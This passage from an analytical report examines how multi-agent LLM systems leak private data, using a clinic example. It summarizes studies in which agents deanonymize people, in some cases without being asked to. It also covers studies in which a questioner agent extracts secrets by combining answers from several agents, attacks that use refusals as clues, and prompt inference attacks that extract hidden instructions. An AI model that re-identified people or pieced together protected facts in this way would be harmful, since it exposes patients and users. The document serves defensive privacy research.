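According to Lahjouji and Colaco, information-flow control is the only kind of safeguard they surveyed that covers both leaks from combined facts and inference across sessions. It does so only in a limited sense, because someone still has to write the rule that forbids two facts from appearing together. Such a rule doesn't cover the three-hour slot, where there is no second fact to watch for.

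### How well models read weak cues

Nobody has given the scheduler the clinic's percentages, but a model that has read a lot of medical text may well associate weekly three-hour visits with chemotherapy. The best recent evidence that models draw such conclusions comes from attempts to identify anonymous people.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymized source and a second source that overlapped with it, with exactly one correct match between them. Some prompts asked for the match, while others asked only for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 cases when asked. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced the matching but also made them worse at the task.

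The same researchers repeated a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings. The agent saw a few of one person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The hand-built algorithm from the original attack found it 56.0% to 60.2% of the time, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. With eight ratings, all of them were nearly always right.

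In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify people by searching the open web. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarized each user's posts, and removed names, handles and links. The agent identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify. The Hacker News rate would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous, since these users had published their identities.

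In these experiments, the agents worked alone and recovered names rather than diagnoses. The models are also about a year old, so current ones probably do better. The unprompted matches are the most worrying result for the clinic, because a scheduler has no reason to look for a diagnosis either. A pseudonym such as "Patient 7F" won't protect Ruiz well if the same message mentions her job and town. The scheduler doesn't need a web search tool, so the clinic can at least make sure it doesn't have one.

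### Facts split across several agents

Combining facts from several agents is harder to notice, because each agent sees only its own answer. For *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) built 119 scenarios to test this. In one, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second has purchase records, and the third has insurance claims. An agent that questions all three can learn that a customer named John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and that he has no diagnosed heart condition. It can then conclude that he is privately checking himself for one.

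The questioner received a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order, so the test measures how well the other agents resist a competent attack. It does not show how often an agent would think of the attack itself. In matching scenarios, the questioner combined facts for a harmless purpose, and the other agents were supposed to help.

The researchers compared several defences. In the simplest, each agent reasons step by step about its own data before it answers. In the "theory of mind" defence, it also estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to find out. In the group defence, the agents share their records of past questions and answers, then vote on each new question, and a single vote against blocks it. The table gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed to get the secret, followed by the share of benign ones in which it got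 what it needed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Guessing the asker's intent | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Group vote | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues say in their abstract that plain reasoning blocks about 39% of sensitive queries, but that figure seems to come from a Gemini run in which the agents also had a list of sensitive combinations and a history of earlier questions.

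Even 31% may overstate the share of attacks that the agents blocked. With plain reasoning, Qwen's questioner got the secret in 68.9% of the sensitive scenarios and the harmless answer in 68.9% of the benign ones. Gemini's two rates also matched, at 65.9%. Unlike GPT-5's agents, these agents showed no sign of telling the two kinds of request apart, so many of the "blocked" attacks may be mistakes by the questioner.

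Guessing the asker's intent stopped far more attacks, but success on harmless requests fell by about 12 percentage points with Qwen and 13 with Gemini. The group vote caused no such drop compared with plain reasoning, though with at most 119 scenarios, differences of a few points mean little. Patil and colleagues also report how often a defence both blocked the harmful request in a pair and allowed the harmless one. The group vote did this in 52.9% to 61.8% of pairs, so even a good defence often got at least one of the two requests wrong.

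Both of the stronger defences relied on information that the clinic would have to supply. The agents received a list of the combinations to protect, so someone had already noticed that purchases and insurance claims together could reveal a heart problem. The voters also had one another's question histories. If the clinic's billing agent and scheduler pooled their histories, each would have the other's answers and could make the inference they were voting to prevent. It would be safer to give the pooled history to a separate checker that does no other work.

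A list and a history were nearly enough for GPT-5, without any guessing or voting. With the list and only its own history, a GPT-5 agent blocked 92.1% of attacks and allowed 64.0% of benign requests. The same additions did not help Qwen, which blocked 29.8% of attacks.

### A search that found no reconstruction

In October 2026, Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same problem in logs of ordinary teamwork and did not find it. They had a model judge whether a reader could recover the protected value from text that did not disclose it. People then checked every case the model flagged.

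| What the judge read | Cases | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views together | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

None of the 179,098 total cases had a confirmed reconstruction. Most of the flagged cases were errors, such as picking a decoy value. In 60 of the flagged cases the true value did appear, but one agent already had it word for word, so no agent had to infer it.

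The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest, because they tested different kinds of secrets. Patil and colleagues built every scenario so that the secret could be inferred from the pieces. Ogundoyin and Ikram used scenarios written to test over-sharing, and many of the secrets in them, such as account numbers, can't be inferred. An agent can't work out Ruiz's insurance number from her appointments, for example. Only some of the secrets, such as a diagnosis, followed from other facts. When Wu and Gong designed workflows around combinations of facts that reveal a secret, most of the models they tested failed in most of the workflows.

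Nobody in the October test was trying to find the secret, either. The judge only read finished logs, whereas Patil and colleagues' questioner could choose its next question after each answer. The judge also saw at most two channels or two agents at a time, and some of Patil and colleagues' secrets can only be pieced together from three agents.

The October test also counted only cases where an agent recovered the value itself. If a booking raised an agent's estimate of the chance that a patient had cancer from 2% to 55%, the test probably would not have counted it, although most patients would consider it a leak.

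The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. People checked the 550 cases that the judge flagged, not the 178,548 that it passed, so the result depends on how well the judge spots inferences. The 172,949 pairs also come from at most 485 scenarios, which the researchers ran in six layouts, so many pairs are near-repeats. If each scenario counts once, finding nothing in 485 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Ogundoyin and Ikram acknowledge that a more capable adversary might succeed, but they still conclude that the tests confirm that direct disclosure "is where these systems actually leak".

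The null result is still a good reason for a clinic with limited time to deal with over-sharing first. Testing whether agents can infer secrets makes most sense for the few that the clinic's bookings, prescriptions and approvals could reveal.

### Refusals and choices as cues

An agent can also learn from what another agent declines to do. *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021), a set of university course slides, gives the standard database example. A user without clearance tries to add an entry for Ann, who already has a secret one. If the database rejects the new entry, the user can infer that a secret entry about Ann exists. Some multilevel databases therefore accept the new entry and keep both versions, which produces the contradictory records and cover stories that Anderson and colleagues warn about.

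The clinic can run into this when the scheduler asks why a visit takes three hours. Suppose the orchestrator declines to explain for 90% of the cancer patients in the long slots and for 5% of the other patients in them. A refusal is then 18 times as likely for a cancer patient. The odds of cancer were 120 to 98 after the booking, and the refusal multiplies them by 18:

(120 × 18) / (120 × 18 + 98) ≈ 96%

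The orchestrator was trying to be discreet, but it has nearly confirmed the diagnosis. It would reveal nothing extra if it gave the same answer about every long visit, such as "I can't discuss reasons for appointments." The selective refusals in Patil and colleagues' defences carry the same risk, because an asker can learn something from where the answers stop.

Tool calls, delays and the number of messages could also reveal a secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for such traces in 244 pairs of runs that were identical except for the protected value, which neither run disclosed. They described each run by 33 features that contain no part of the value, such as counts of tool calls, and trained a simple classifier to identify which run in a pair was which. Guessing would score 50%, and the classifier scored 50.2% after one turn, 56.6% after five and 50.0% after twenty.

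The peak at five turns was too large to be chance, but the classifier may have detected the order in which the versions were generated rather than the secret, because the researchers had always generated one version of each pair first. Four of the classifier's eleven strongest features consistently leaned toward the same side of the pair. The secret would not explain this, since its values were assigned to the versions arbitrarily.

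For the same reason, the test is also a weak way to look for real traces. If hepatitis C leads to an extra tool call, and the hepatitis C run comes first in some pairs and second in others, the effect will cancel out for a classifier trained only to tell first runs from second runs. So the test didn't find a behavioural leak, but it didn't come close to excluding one either. A better test would use one invented patient. The clinic could give her hepatitis C in fifty runs and asthma in fifty more, in random order, and compare what the billing agent sees. A request for advance approval that appeared in only one group would be easy to spot.

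### What mathematics can bound

Researchers measure how much an output reveals about a secret with mutual information:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the secret S before someone sees the output O, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Quantitative information flow calculates these quantities for ordinary programs by analysing their code. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that this method doesn't suit language models, because nobody can determine a model's behaviour from its code and its output is open-ended prose. The system in that paper instead limits how much data can leave, much as a bit budget does.

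Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, bound the leakage along a chain of agents, each of which has private data and passes its output to the next. Let Sᵢ be agent i's private data and Oᵢ its output, and suppose that each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own data. Their theorem states that for N agents

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

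A leak from the first agent in a chain of five therefore adds sixteen times as much to the limit as an equal leak from the last. If each agent leaks at most 0.1 bits, the limit is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks grow exponentially with the length of the chain and that early agents need the strictest control.

The theorem assumes that the agents' secrets are independent and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the message it receives. It also needs a condition that it doesn't list, which is that each agent's ordinary inputs are unrelated to anything earlier in the chain. With that condition, a stronger result follows in one line:

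I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_{N−1} | S_N) ≤ ε_N + I(O_{N−1}; S₁, …, S_{N−1})

The last step holds because the final agent can't have more information about the earlier secrets than the message it received contains. Repeating this step down the chain gives a limit of ε₁ + … + ε_N. The leaks add up rather than doubling at each step, so the limit for the five agents is 0.5 bits instead of 3.1.

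No such limit holds without the condition. Suppose the first agent flips a coin. On heads it truthfully reports whether a patient has cancer, and on tails it reports the opposite. The report alone carries no information, so ε₁ is zero. If the second agent's ordinary inputs include the result of the flip, that agent can work out exactly whether the patient has cancer.

Asif and Amiri's measurements also seem to show leakage growing by a roughly constant amount with each added agent, rather than doubling. In chains of two, three, four and five agents running on a small Llama model, their average estimate of mutual information was 0.49, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.05, though this is a different quantity from the one the theorem bounds. When they trained the agents to reveal less, the estimate fell to between 0.06 and 0.14, and the success rate on benign tasks fell by about six percentage points. That method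 requires retraining the models, so a clinic that rents a commercial model can't use it.

Bounds are more useful when an agent extracts a secret through repeated questions. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) shows that if each answer leaks ℓ bits on average, an attacker needs at least H(S)/ℓ questions, where H(S) is the secret's entropy in bits. At 0.05 bits per answer, a five-digit insurance number with 16.6 bits of entropy would take at least 332 questions.

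*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested a similar rule on seven models, with attacks that included extracting the developer's hidden instructions. As the leak per answer rose, the number of questions an attacker needed fell in proportion. Showing the attacker the model's written reasoning or its word probabilities leaked about another half a bit per question. An extra half-bit would cut the 332 questions to about 30, which is a strong reason not to let the clinic's agents read one another's reasoning logs.

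In the same way, several disguised copies of a number can reveal more than one copy does. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) compares software that uses the same secret key to disguise figures in every prompt with software that picks a new key for each prompt. With a reused key, a series of prompts reveals no more than a single disguised copy of all the figures would. New keys don't guarantee this in general, because each prompt may give another clue to the same number. They are safe in some designs, such as those where the disguise depends only on the order of the figures, because the copies then reveal nothing beyond that order. New pseudonyms for each task are still sensible, but a new disguise for the same debt may help agents work out its size.

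### What the recipient already knows

All these limits apply to what a message adds, not to what the recipient ends up believing. The three-hour slot multiplies the odds of cancer by 60 wherever the clinic is, but the result varies enormously:

| Chance of cancer before the booking | After it |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 50% | 98% |

As with yes-or-no questions, an average can hide this. Across all patients, the long slot reveals only about 0.05 bits about who has cancer.

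Background knowledge can also change how much a message reveals. "Ruiz has the same condition as the patient in room 4" reveals Ruiz's condition to an agent that has room 4's file, but almost nothing to a stranger. The clinic therefore can't calculate a limit from the sentence alone that covers both recipients. Ashby and colleagues rejected many researchers' simplifying assumption that users reason only from what is in the database, because real adversaries also use common sense and knowledge of the field. A language model has a lot of both, and the clinic has no list of what it knows.

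The clinic can still weaken the cue by also using the three-hour slots for other long visits. If 10% of patients without cancer had such a slot, the chance that a patient booked into one has cancer would fall from 55% to 11%. The clinic would need many more long slots, and it would have to know that their length was a cue.
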